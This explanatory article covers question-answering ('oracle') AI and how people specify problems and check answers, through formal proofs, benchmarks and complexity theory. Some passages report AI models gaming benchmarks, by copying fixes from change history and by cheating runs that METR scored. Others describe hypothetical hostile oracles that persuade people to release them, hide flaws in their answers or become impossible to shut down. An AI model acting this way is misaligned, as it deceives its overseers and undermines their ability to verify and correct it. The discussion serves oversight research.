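# Specifying problems and checking answers when an AI system reaches the world only through people

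## A reasoning system that reaches the world only through people

A question-answering system, which writers on AI safety usually call an oracle, is an AI system that affects the world only through the answers it gives to people. It does not build, buy, send or switch on anything itself. Its answers have further effects only when a person reads them and acts on them.

The operator is the person or organisation that asks the system questions and decides what to do with the answers. The evaluator is the person who judges whether an answer is right. When a hospital asks for an analysis of its trial data, the hospital is the operator and the statistician who checks the analysis is the evaluator. A student who asks for help with an integral is both operator and evaluator.

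### The oracle and the tool

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name "oracle AI", according to *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the early debate. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), the fullest early treatment, defines an oracle as an AI "that does not act in the world except by answering questions". The paper considers a hypothetical machine more intelligent than any person, with correspondingly great power to pursue flawed goals. It concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous.

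A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives a reason to think an oracle would be safer than an autonomous system, and the reason does not depend on how the machine works. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build their own values into an autonomous system they considered safe, and the resulting systems would conflict. But they would all describe a safe oracle the same way, as a system that stays where it is and answers accurately, so a safe oracle should be easier to specify. This argument works well for questions of fact but is weaker for questions about which of two policies is better, because an accurate answer then depends on the values the groups dispute.

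In May of the same year, Holden Karnofsky made a similar proposal in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). He was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell and was reviewing the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with risks from advanced AI. He thought the institute had overlooked the difference between a "tool" and an "agent", a distinction that *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces to a July 2011 discussion of his. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can then follow it, change the settings or ignore it.

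Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool as two short programs. Both first calculate which action A would maximize some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. An agent then executes A, while a tool displays A in a form the user can follow, along with its likely consequences and the other actions that scored well. Programmers can choose to display A rather than execute it wherever they can separate the calculation from what follows, which Karnofsky believed was possible in nearly all the software of the time. He also held that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and a tool lets people try out a proposal before committing to it.

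He stressed that his tool was not an oracle. In the discussions he had read, an oracle was an agent with its own goals, locked in a box, whereas a tool would have no goals and therefore no reason to trick anyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, doubted that a system could be highly capable without having goals. In an older passage that Grace (2014) reprints in *Superintelligence 15*, he argued that a system needs goals to decide how to think, for instance which information to gather and which of countless possible responses to choose. His essay *Dreams of Friendliness* adds that a powerful system which does not share human values is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". In the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a reader summarized the institute's position as the claim that nobody could tell a sufficiently advanced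 tool from an agent. Yudkowsky replied that the two might differ somewhat in safety, but that the underlying mathematics was not much easier to get right for a tool.

The dispute over oracles and tools is about how the system works internally. The two look alike to an operator, and someone has to check the answers of both, because even a system with no goals can be wrong.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, as summarised in Grace's reading-group guide, compares the oracle with two other types of system. A "genie" carries out a command and then waits for the next, while a "sovereign" pursues long-range aims on its own. An operator nervous enough to confine a genie closely might do better to give it less access and ask for blueprints instead of actions. The types differ in how people keep control of them, but not in what they could ultimately achieve, since each could more or less imitate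 the others.

### Present uses

Limited oracles have existed for a long time. Bostrom gives the pocket calculator as an example. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) describe computer algebra systems, which differentiate, integrate and solve equations for scientists, as primitive "domain-specific oracles".

In 2026, the description fits any use of an AI model in which the output goes only to a person. A mathematician receives a proof, a manufacturer receives a design for a part, and a ministry receives an analysis of its tax data. A programmer receives code and reviews it before anyone runs it. Code fits the description slightly less well, because once people run it, it acts without anyone intervening between one line and the next.

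Many AI systems in 2026 also act directly by running the programs they write, operating websites and changing files. In those uses they fall outside the definition, so the same model can be a question-answering system or something else depending on what its operator has connected it to. (A system administrator commenting under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* called the passage from answering to acting "a natural progression".) A system that looks things up on the internet before it answers is a borderline case, because the lookup is itself a small action in the world. Karnofsky would have let a tool work from fixed data, perhaps with a short list of harmless ways to fetch more, and had it ask people for anything else.

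### A bridge support, from request to river

This arrangement leaves people to state the problem and test the answer. To state the problem, they write a specification, which describes the task exactly and gives the test that an acceptable answer must pass. Both jobs are harder than they look, even for a simple request.

Suppose a county roads office decides to ask a question-answering system to design a support for the middle of a new river bridge. The office starts with a wish for a bridge that stays up, costs little and does no damage to the river. An engineer turns the wish into written requirements. The support must be six metres tall, made of concrete, and able to carry 3,000 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 tonnes. Her test for the design is that the stress in the concrete under full load must stay below a third of the concrete's strength.

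The written specification can already be incomplete or wrong. Floods can wash away the riverbed around a bridge support, a process engineers call scour. The specification doesn't mention scour, so a design can meet every listed requirement and still collapse in the first wet winter. The specification can also include a wrong figure, such as a load based on a traffic count from twenty years ago.

Next the system has to interpret what the engineer wrote. If she wrote "six metres tall", she may not notice that she hasn't said whether to measure from the riverbed or from the top of the foundation, because she knows which she meant. Karnofsky expected no deliberate trickery from a tool, but he did expect it to misinterpret a question now and then and so rank the wrong option first.

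Even if the system understands the question correctly, it may still make mistakes in its reasoning, such as miscalculating or assuming firm gravel where the site survey found clay.

The answer is a set of drawings for a column one square metre in cross-section. The evaluator, another engineer in the office, divides 3,000 kilonewtons by one square metre and gets a stress of 3 megapascals. Ordinary concrete can bear about 30, so the design passes. Her arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't test for scour, since the stress would still be 3 megapascals on the day before the flood undermined the foundation. An evaluator who works only from the specification will miss whatever it leaves out. She can also make errors of her own, by trusting a design because the drawing looks good or by rejecting a sound one because its shape is unfamiliar.

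People can still misapply a correct answer after the evaluator accepts it. For example, the contractor might pour weaker concrete than specified, or the office might open the bridge to heavier lorries than the page allowed for.

Checking is simple when the evaluator has the ground truth, the correct answer known independently of the system being checked. She has it for the stress, which she can work out by hand. But the office cares about whether the support will stand for fifty years, and nobody knows that on the day of the decision. The test in a specification is therefore usually a stand-in for what people want, chosen because someone can carry it out now.

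LessWrong distinguishes a question-answerer from an "advisor", which works out what people ought to do, and a "predictor", which gives probabilities for future data, but says that a question-answerer can be hard to tell from an advisor. The technical-sounding request "Design a support" also calls for advice, because hundreds of designs would pass the engineer's test, and choosing among them means weighing money against the fish and the view. If the specification doesn't set those weights, the system sets them by choosing a design, and the office may never learn that there was a decision to make.

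### Harm that arrives through people

The main attraction of letting an AI system reach the world only through people is that they have a chance to refuse a bad design before it harms anyone. But if they miss the flaw in a bridge design and build it, the bridge will fall just as it would have if a machine had built it.

Another commenter under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* pressed this point against Karnofsky's example. Driving directions are probably fine, the commenter argued, but a large and complicated plan that people follow without really understanding why may not be. The commenter expected most of the benefit of a very capable system to come from such plans. If that is right, a person's approval gives the least protection when the system's answers are most valuable.

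Karnofsky would presumably reply that the tool displays its reasoning, the likely consequences and the alternatives, so the user need not follow it blindly. Grace identifies a difficulty with this when discussing genies that describe their plans before carrying them out. A conversation is too short to describe the whole future, so the machine must summarise, and the listener will notice a ruinous detail only if the summary draws attention to it. If the machine is mistaken about what the listener values, and has no sign of the mistake, it has no reason to mention that detail. The same holds for any long answer. If the office receives two hundred pages of bridge design with a two-page summary, it depends on whatever produced the summary.

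The problems described so far involve no hostile intent, but the companion paper to *Thinking inside the box* considers a system with hostile aims. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* lists what such a system might attempt through answers alone, including persuading people to give it more power and offering brilliant technology with a hidden flaw. That paper also warns that an economy could come to rely on the system so heavily that nobody dared to turn it off. Sarma and Hay worry that a larger AI system could exploit defects in a narrow mathematical component to supply answers that are difficult to verify, in service of plans unknown to the user. These arguments concern hypothetical systems, and the persuasion experiments cited in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* used people. Yudkowsky played a confined AI, and the other players stood to earn ten dollars if they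 refused to release it. He persuaded them to let him out in three of five attempts. Five games between people cannot show how often a machine would succeed, but they do show that words alone can influence what people do.

An operator with bad intentions can misuse an oracle that works exactly as intended, as Bostrom's book also notes. Better checking does not prevent this, because the oracle's answers are correct.

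### What the evaluator is able to check

How much an evaluator can protect the operator depends on how her abilities compare with the system's. There are three cases, and the bridge can illustrate them all.

Sometimes the evaluator could have found the answer herself. A bridge engineer could design a plain concrete column in a week, for example. The system saves her that time, but if she doubts its design she can do the work herself and compare. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes a procedure in which the operator asks only questions that people could solve given enough time, then picks, say, a thousand answers at random and tests them exhaustively. The operator must choose which answers to test after the system has given them, because a system that could tell which questions people would check might answer those differently. If all thousand are right, simple statistics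 give about 95 per cent confidence that fewer than three answers in a thousand are wrong across the whole pool. This is a strong guarantee for little work, but it covers only the kinds of question sampled. The tests do not show whether the system is equally reliable on problems that people could not solve.

In other cases the evaluator could not have found the answer but can check it. Suppose the system proposes a branching support, lighter and cheaper than a column, in a shape that no engineer in the office would have thought of. Standard structural software can still compute the stresses in it. The evaluator can check the design without understanding how anyone could have arrived at the shape, as long as the software is sound and the specification mentions scour.

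Sometimes she can do neither. For example, the system might recommend a new composite material and support its claim that the material will last fifty years with a theory of ageing that it worked out for the purpose. The evaluator can read every sentence of the theory and still be unable to tell whether it is true. She might put the question to several differently built systems that cannot communicate, as the same paper suggests, because a lie would then succeed only if they all happened to tell the same one. This helps less against an honest error that all the systems picked up from the same textbooks.

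Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to let people supervise systems that outperform them on the task at hand. Some of these methods try to make judgement possible where the evaluator can neither find nor check an answer, and others try to turn such a question into one that she can check. A single request can include both checkable and uncheckable questions. For example, the office may be able to verify the stress in the composite support but not its lifespan. What can be checked also depends on the people and time available. An office with a retired bridge builder on call and a month to spare can check things that a junior engineer with one free afternoon cannot.

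## Turning what is wanted into an exact problem

A specification is faithful if it means what its author intended. The bridge engineer's was unfaithful because it left out scour. An author can lose her meaning when she puts her intention into words or when she turns those words into a test that someone can carry out.

### Sorting a list

Suppose an operator gives a system the numbers 3, 1, 2, 1 and asks it to sort them. She wants 1, 1, 2, 3. Her first specification is "the output is in order", meaning that no number is larger than the one after it.

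The right answer meets this condition, but so do the list 5, 6, 7 and the empty list. A list fails only if two neighbours are in the wrong order, and an empty list has no neighbours. A system could therefore pass every time by returning an empty list.

The operator forgot to write that the output must contain the numbers she put in, probably because nobody sorting a list by hand would think of throwing the numbers away. If she adds only that the output must be as long as the input, 0, 0, 0, 0 passes. If she instead requires the same values as in the input, 1, 2, 3 passes, with one of the two 1s missing. If she requires both, 1, 2, 3, 3 still passes, because it has four numbers and the right three values. She needs to require that each value occur in the output exactly as many times as in the input.

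With that condition, only one list can pass. If two lists pass, each is in order and so begins with its smallest value. They contain the same values, so they begin with the same number. After we remove one copy of that number from each, the lists are still in order and still contain each value equally often, so they again begin with the same number. Repeating this until nothing is left shows that the two lists are identical. Since the correctly sorted list passes, it is the only one that does.

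The specification now settles which numbers come out and in what order, but it may still leave out things the operator cares about. If she sorts patients by age, two patients of the same age can come out in either order, although the clinic may want whoever arrived first to stay first. The specification also sets no time limit, so a program could try every possible arrangement until it found one in order. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 billion billion arrangements.

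More can be lost when the operator turns the specification into a test. For a single list, the evaluator can check everything by comparing neighbours and counting values. But if the operator asked for a program that sorts any list, the specification covers infinitely many lists, and the evaluator can try only some of them. If she tries a thousand, a program that stores those thousand answers and returns an empty list for everything else will pass. Passing a wrong answer in this way is called a false acceptance. A test can also be stricter than the specification. If the test requires commas between the numbers and the specification doesn't, a correct program that prints spaces will fail, which is called a false rejection.

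### What a machine can settle

Testing the program on a thousand lists can miss errors that a proof covering every possible list would rule out. But a proof would not help the operator who forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input, because a program that always returns an empty list provably satisfies "the output is in order".

Mathematicians meet the same problem when they write theorems in a proof assistant, software in which statements and proofs are code. Translating ordinary mathematics into this code is called formalisation, and the examples below mostly use a proof assistant called Lean. A small part of the software, the kernel, checks every logical step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, but the kernel can't check whether that statement is the theorem the mathematician had in mind.

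Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argue that machines cannot settle this question even in principle. Their reasoning comes from the philosopher James Fetzer's 1988 work on computer programs. As they restate it, a proof relates formal objects to one another, so it cannot show that a formal object matches something outside the formal system, such as the behaviour of a physical machine.

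In their version, someone wants a machine to check whether a formal statement S means the same as an informal question Q. A mechanical comparison needs two formal statements, so someone must first write a formal version of Q, called S′. The machine may then prove that S and S′ are equivalent, but this leaves the same kind of question open, namely whether S′ means the same as Q. Writing a third formal version would raise that question again. The process ends when a person judges, without a proof, that some formal statement means what people meant by Q.

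This shows that nobody can prove that a formal statement is faithful to the original sentence. Kallel and El Louadi also conclude that no tool can check faithfulness, but that conclusion assumes every machine check is a formal comparison. A language model can compare an ordinary sentence with a formal statement and point out a missing condition. Its output is not a proof and may be wrong, but the same is true of a human expert's opinion. Kallel and El Louadi object that researchers score automatic translators on questions that people have already paired with formal statements, so a good score cannot certify the translation of a new question. They are right, but a good score is still some evidence about how well the translator will handle new questions.

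Software can also make the human judgement easier by searching for thousands of cases that might reveal a mistake in the specification. If it shows the operator that her specification accepts an empty list, she still has to judge that this is not what she wanted, but she can see that at once. Judging whether the whole specification is right is much harder.

The argument better supports leaving the final word to people. A specification is supposed to record what some person or group wants. If they have not decided whether patients of equal age should keep their order of arrival, no machine can find the answer by studying the specification more closely, so someone has to ask them.

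### Six kinds of mismatch

Kallel and El Louadi give auditors of formal statements a checklist of six ways a statement can differ from the question people meant. Two of their examples come from the computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, and the other four come from ten results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026.

| Mismatch | How the formal statement differs | Example |
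|---|---|---|
| Order of quantifiers | "For every … there is" changes places with "there is … for every" | The constant in the Kepler proof |
| Reformulated target | The author proves a more convenient statement and argues on paper that it amounts to the same thing | Packings inside a finite container instead of packings of all space |
| Home-made definition | The author defines a standard notion afresh instead of using a shared library's version | 218 such definitions in the OpenAI release |
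| Narrower range | The statement covers fewer objects than the question | A property of groups that the code tests only against spaces in a limited size class |
| Condition met only by construction | The right condition is present, but the object that meets it may not be the intended one | A disputed counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Alain Connes |
| Home-made encoding | A claim about computation relies on the author's own model of a computer | A result on the difficulty of a problem used in cryptography |

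The Kepler conjecture, from 1611, is that no arrangement of equal balls fills a larger share of space than the pyramid in which people stack cannonballs. That share is π/√18, or about 74 per cent. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, give every ball a radius of 1 and describe a packing by the set V of the balls' centres, which must lie at least 2 apart. Write N(V, r) for the number of centres within a distance r of a fixed point. Their formal theorem is then:

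For every packing V there is a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1, N(V, r) ≤ πr³/√18 + cr².

Each ball has 1/r³ of the volume of a container of radius r. Dividing both sides by r³ therefore shows that the balls fill at most about π/√18 + c/r of the container. As the container grows, c/r shrinks to nothing, which leaves Kepler's figure. Exchanging the first two quantifiers gives a different theorem:

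There is a number c such that, for every packing V and every r ≥ 1, N(V, r) ≤ πr³/√18 + cr².

In the first version each packing may have its own c, while in the second a single c must work for all of them. For a packing of only fifty balls, the first version is trivially true, because c = 50 always works, so it does not limit how tightly fifty balls can fit. The second version limits how many balls fit in a container of a given size. Scharf (2017), in *On a Detail in Hales's "Dense Sphere Packings"*, pointed out that bounds on finite packings need a constant that does not depend on the packing, and worked one out. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, gives its value as 24,373, which is not the best possible.

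Kallel and El Louadi present this as a case where the formal statement fell short of the intended one, a stronger claim than their sources make. Scharf writes that the weaker bound implies the Kepler conjecture. Hales and colleagues knew that a single constant exists and chose to formalise the weaker version. The kernel would accept a correct proof of either version. Their theorem is faithful to Kepler's question about filling all of space, but it would be the wrong theorem for someone who wanted a limit on finite packings.

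The same theorem is an example of a reformulated target. Hales and colleagues replaced the density of an infinite packing, which is defined as a limit, with a count of balls in a finite container. They explained the change, but the kernel doesn't check the step back to Kepler's claim (dividing by r³ and letting r grow), which is done on paper.

In the other four cases, Kallel and El Louadi claim only that an auditor has something to check. Home-made definitions add to the work because they haven't had the scrutiny that many people have given the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The fifth kind may be a combination of the others. In the disputed counterexample, the formal statement includes the condition that critics say the constructed groups fail to meet, and Kallel and El Louadi find that the code defines this condition in the standard way. If the definitions are right and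 the kernel accepted the proof, the formal groups meet the condition. The remaining doubt must be about the definitions, or about whether the written account describes the same groups as the code.

### How often careful authors get it wrong

*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) presents AnnalsChallenge, a collection of the main theorems from 50 papers that this leading journal has published since 2020. The team wrote each theorem in Lean by hand, without its proof. The work took ten months. They used Mathlib's definitions wherever they could, then reviewed every statement for missing conditions, extreme cases and misreadings of the paper. When they couldn't tell what a theorem was meant to say, they asked the mathematicians who wrote the paper.

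They ran AI audits only after that, first with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, then with Claude again. They prompted the models to look for subtle errors and suggested proving or disproving special cases. For 32 papers, the audits found nothing of mathematical importance. For 11, they found mistakes in the formalisation that the human review had missed. For the other 7, the published theorem itself lacked an assumption and was false as written.

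Most of the missing assumptions were trivial. One theorem needed a set to be non-empty, and another needed a certain number to be at least 3. Specialists supply such conditions without noticing, just as the operator assumed that sorting keeps the numbers. Human reviewers had already caught two similar slips in other papers, one of them a definition with "least" where the author meant "greatest".

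Mistakes in 11 of 50 statements is a high rate for experts who took this much care. It may understate the problem, because the audits could have missed some mistakes and the team started with the theorems that were easiest to state, taking 36 of the 50 from the easiest of five levels. Since publication, nobody has found another mistake, and by 2 October 2026 outside teams had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the statements. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because a statement can be proved true and still be weaker than the theorem in the paper.

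*Formal Conjectures*, a larger collection of research problems in Lean that Google DeepMind opened to the public in May 2025, has needed many more corrections. Browning and colleagues counted 511 merged fixes and 3,604 statements on 2 October 2026. That is roughly one fix for every seven statements, but it isn't an error rate, because some statements needed several. The project's own paper, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), counts differently and reports 291 corrected mistakes and 7,559 statements, thousands of which are small supporting ones.

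An audit of 100 statements that the project had frozen for comparing AI systems gives a better idea of the rate. It found that 14 were unfaithful, which the paper treats as a minimum. Seven of these had shifted slightly in meaning but were still at least as hard as the intended problem, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. The weaker ones matter most to someone checking an AI system's answers, because the system can produce a valid proof of an easier problem and appear to have solved the real one.

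Of the 291 corrected mistakes, 87 per cent arose when people translated an accurate source into Lean. The most common kind was a misrepresentation, such as a dropped condition or a wrong quantifier. The second most common was a misunderstanding of how Lean represents things. For example, its natural numbers include 0, and subtracting them never gives a result below 0, so 3 − 5 equals 0. A few were misplaced brackets. The other 13 per cent came from the sources, mainly from unwritten conventions.

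When a question asks for a value, the answer can change the question's meaning. Suppose a system is asked to fill in the blank in "1/2 × 2 = …". The expected answer is 1, but if the system answers with the natural number 0, Lean can interpret the whole equation as whole-number arithmetic, where 1/2 rounds down to 0, and accept it. *Formal Conjectures* prevents this by requiring the problem's author to declare in advance what kind of number the answer must be. A system can still answer "What is the smallest n with this property?" with "the smallest n with this property", which may be provably correct but is useless. The paper leaves it to people, or to AI systems able to reason about mathematics, to judge whether an answer is meaningful.

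### Tests for computer code

Programmers usually check code with tests instead of proofs, so they face both losses at once. SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, is built from faults that people reported in twelve open-source Python projects and that programmers later fixed. An AI model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The model cannot see the tests that decide whether the patch passes. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The others already pass and should still pass afterward, to show that the patch broke nothing else.

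OpenAI found that some of these tests rejected correct patches, and that many of the reports were vague enough to allow several reasonable solutions when the tests accepted only one. In 2024 it asked experienced software engineers to review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept the 500 that passed review. This selection, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard measure of how well AI models write code.

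OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, which covered 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent of the tasks, the tests were too narrow, so a patch could solve the reported problem and still fail.

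The 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model kept failing, and a broken test is one reason a model fails. But it means that about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16 per cent, were flawed even after three engineers had approved each one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, these tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading because they came from real software projects, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Reports in real projects are messages between colleagues who already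 know the code, so they aren't meant to specify a problem completely for a stranger.

Reviewing the tasks a model failed is a good way to find false rejections, but false acceptances are among the tasks it passed, so someone has to read the passing patches to find them. The best judges are the projects' maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes to accept. A maintainer would reject a patch that passed every test but broke an untested feature or was too hard for others to understand and repair later.

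A model can also pass a test in a way that the test's designers didn't think to forbid. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied the solution from the project's change history. Those patches might well be correct, which may be enough for an operator who only wants the fault repaired, but they don't show whether the model can repair faults itself.

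How to count attempts in which a model cheats can matter more than anything else in a measurement. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. In June 2026 its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The model's behaviour was the same in both cases, so the range comes from ambiguity about what counts as completing a task.

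### Testing a specification before using it

All these mistakes were in specifications that someone had read and approved. Reading is a poor check because the author, and often the reviewer, sees the intended meaning even when it isn't on the page. Other checks use the specification to produce a result that someone can compare with what they wanted.

The simplest way to check a formal definition is to try it on cases with known answers. *Formal Conjectures* once defined a polynomial with only odd coefficients by requiring the coefficient of every power of x to be odd. The polynomial 3 + x should qualify, because its coefficients are 3 and 1. But Lean also gives it a coefficient of 0 for x², x³ and every higher power, and 0 is even, so no polynomial could satisfy the definition. Testing it on 3 + x would have revealed the error immediately. The correction was to count coefficients only up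 to the polynomial's highest power. The project now encourages contributors to supply small proven test statements with each new definition, and has 2,144 of them. These tests catch only the kinds of error that someone thought to test for.

The operator with the list needed to test her specification on wrong answers as well as correct ones, since the correct answer 1, 1, 2, 3 passed even her first specification. The wrong answers could include an empty list, a list with a number missing, and a list with one number repeated in place of another. Any that pass point to a condition she left out. Someone writing software tests should try them on broken patches, which should fail, and on correct patches written in an unusual way, which should pass. Trying unusual correct patches would expose the narrow tests in SWE-bench.

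AI systems can look for such failures without being told where to look. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, regularly tries to prove and to disprove the statements in *Formal Conjectures*, and when people inspect its results they mostly find misformalised statements. A disproof of something experts believe suggests that the formal statement is missing a condition, and a very short proof of a famous open problem suggests that the formal statement is easier than the intended problem. This search finds many mistakes, but it can miss a subtly wrong statement for years if that statement is as hard to settle as the right one.

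Translating a specification back into plain language lets people judge it without reading code. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where AI agents supply Lean proofs and people audit only the main statements and definitions. An agent receives the Lean code of a statement, but not the source it came from, and writes out the code's literal meaning in ordinary mathematics. A person then compares this with the source. The agent must not see the source, because it might then describe what the statement ought to say.

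The statement in their example is that two conditions are equivalent, each requiring a finite set of numbers. In its translation, the agent points out that the two sets need not be related, that either may be empty, and that the statement includes the case n = 0. An author would probably not mention any of these points, and any of them could be a mistake. But the agent can also make mistakes, and a tired reader can overlook a difference between two similar paragraphs. Chen and colleagues cite an audit by Bourigault and colleagues in which only about 43 per cent of proved statements were faithful, and they still require a person to confirm every main statement individually.

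A second person can write the specification without seeing the first version. If the two versions disagree about some case, then one of the writers made a mistake or the original request was ambiguous. For example, one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions originally asked, in one line, whether a function takes infinitely many values of a certain kind. Repeated attempts to formalise it in Lean showed that it needed several further conditions, including that a number k be greater than 3 and not a power of two, and the published question now includes them. Agreement between two versions is less informative, because both writers may have copied the same error from their source. Two people who faithfully transcribed one of the seven defective *Annals* theorems, for example, would have agreed on a false statement.

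When two formal versions exist, a proof assistant can sometimes prove them equivalent. Nobody then needs to compare them by eye, and the evaluator can read whichever she understands better. An operator who doubts her rule about counting values could have a computer prove that it accepts exactly what a trusted sorting program returns. Someone who writes their own definition could prove that it agrees with Mathlib's, if Mathlib has one, so that later readers don't have to check it. Kallel and El Louadi's argument still applies, because someone has to judge that the trusted version is right, but they can choose one that many people have already used and corrected.

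A statement that other people published before the answer existed gives similar protection, because whoever produced the answer could not have adjusted the question to fit it. According to *Formal Conjectures*, mathematicians confirmed two results announced in 2026 by proving statements that were already in the collection. OpenAI also used the collection's statement for its result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. However, as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) explains, that result covers only versions of the problem in which an outside force drives the fluid, and most people who speak of the Navier–Stokes problem mean the versions without one.

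## When an answer is easier to check than to find

The evaluator could check the branching bridge support but could not have come up with it. The same advantage is easiest to see with whole numbers.

### Two primes

Suppose an operator asks for two prime numbers whose product is 8,051. (A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself.) The simplest way to find them is to try dividing 8,051 by each prime in order. None of the first 22 primes, from 2 to 79, divides it evenly. The twenty-third, 83, goes into it exactly 97 times.

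An evaluator who asks for the prime factors of 8,051 and receives "83 and 97" can confirm the product with one multiplication. She doesn't need to know how the system found the numbers or whether it is trustworthy. She must also check that both numbers are prime, because otherwise 1 × 8,051 would pass. That takes a few divisions here and is quick even for large numbers. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) recounts that in 2002 three computer scientists in Kanpur found a fast way to test whether any number is prime.

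The gap between the work of finding the primes and the work of checking them grows with the size of the numbers. If each prime has 300 digits, trying primes in order means testing more than 10²⁹⁶ of them. Checking the answer by multiplying the two primes takes about 90,000 one-digit multiplications, which a computer does in an instant. Much better search methods exist, but RSA, a widely used form of encryption, is safe only if none of them is fast enough to find the primes.

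An easy check also makes an unreliable system useful. Suppose a system has a one-in-fifty chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. The chance that 200 attempts include at least one right answer is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent, and an evaluator with a perfect check can pick it out. But if her check also passes one wrong answer in fifty, she will end up with about four right answers and four wrong ones on average, and she won't be able to tell them apart.

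### Certificates, and why they work in one direction

A certificate is extra information, supplied with an answer, that makes the answer easy to check. If the question is whether 8,051 has a factor other than 1 and itself, the answer is "yes" and 83 is a certificate.

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every true "yes" has a certificate a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no questions a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Everything in P is also in NP, because a computer that can answer a question quickly can ignore the certificate.

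As of November 2026, nobody knew whether the two classes are the same. If they are, a fast method exists for finding any solution that a computer can check quickly, and the advantage in the factoring example is not real. Most researchers suspect they differ, according to Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023).

The best-known question in NP is 3-SAT. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) describes it as a set of on/off switches with a list of rules. Each rule mentions at most three switches, for example "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is off, or switch 3 is on". The question is whether any setting of the switches obeys every rule. Such a setting is its own certificate, since the evaluator can check it against each rule. Researchers care about 3-SAT because they can translate every other question in NP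 into it.

A "no" is different. Take two switches and four rules:

- switch 1 is on or switch 2 is on
- switch 1 is off or switch 2 is off
- switch 1 is on or switch 2 is off
- switch 1 is off or switch 2 is on

The evaluator showed that no setting works by checking all four and finding that each breaks one rule. With 100 switches, there are about 10³⁰ settings, too many to check this way. Some impossible puzzles have short proofs, for instance when one rule directly contradicts another. But nobody has found a kind of certificate that stays short for every impossible puzzle, and nobody has proved that there isn't one.

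The history of prime numbers is a reason to be cautious about saying that a claim cannot be checked. "8,053 is prime" is also a claim of absence, because it says that no smaller number above 1 divides 8,053. Researchers have known since the mid-1970s that every prime has a short certificate proving it is prime, so a checker doesn't need to try the possible divisors. The Kanpur method later made the certificate unnecessary too.

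### The claim against the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed an assumption stronger than "P and NP differ". Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that every method for 3-SAT needs at least about 2 to the power δn steps on the hardest puzzles with n switches, where δ is a fixed number above zero. If δ were a tenth, every ten extra switches would double this minimum. Hundreds of papers build on the hypothesis, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

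On 26 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved it. Both models produced algorithms that count the settings obeying every rule. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of both as 2 to a power of roughly

C · n · (log log n) / √(log n),

where C is a constant. As n grows, the fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero and eventually falls below any δ, which is why the algorithms contradict the hypothesis.

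The fraction shrinks very slowly. With C = 1 and natural logarithms, it is about 0.71 for a million switches and still 0.36 for 10¹⁰⁰. OpenAI's paper doesn't state C. Dias and Lima calculate that if C is 2, the algorithm beats trying every setting only beyond about 10³² switches. If C is 3, the figure is about 10¹²⁶, far more than the atoms in the observable universe. They also worked out the constants in OpenAI's proof for puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch, where the proof guarantees no saving on any puzzle small enough to write down. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) finds that algorithms of the type Anthropic's model used gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches, though a different algorithm could do better.

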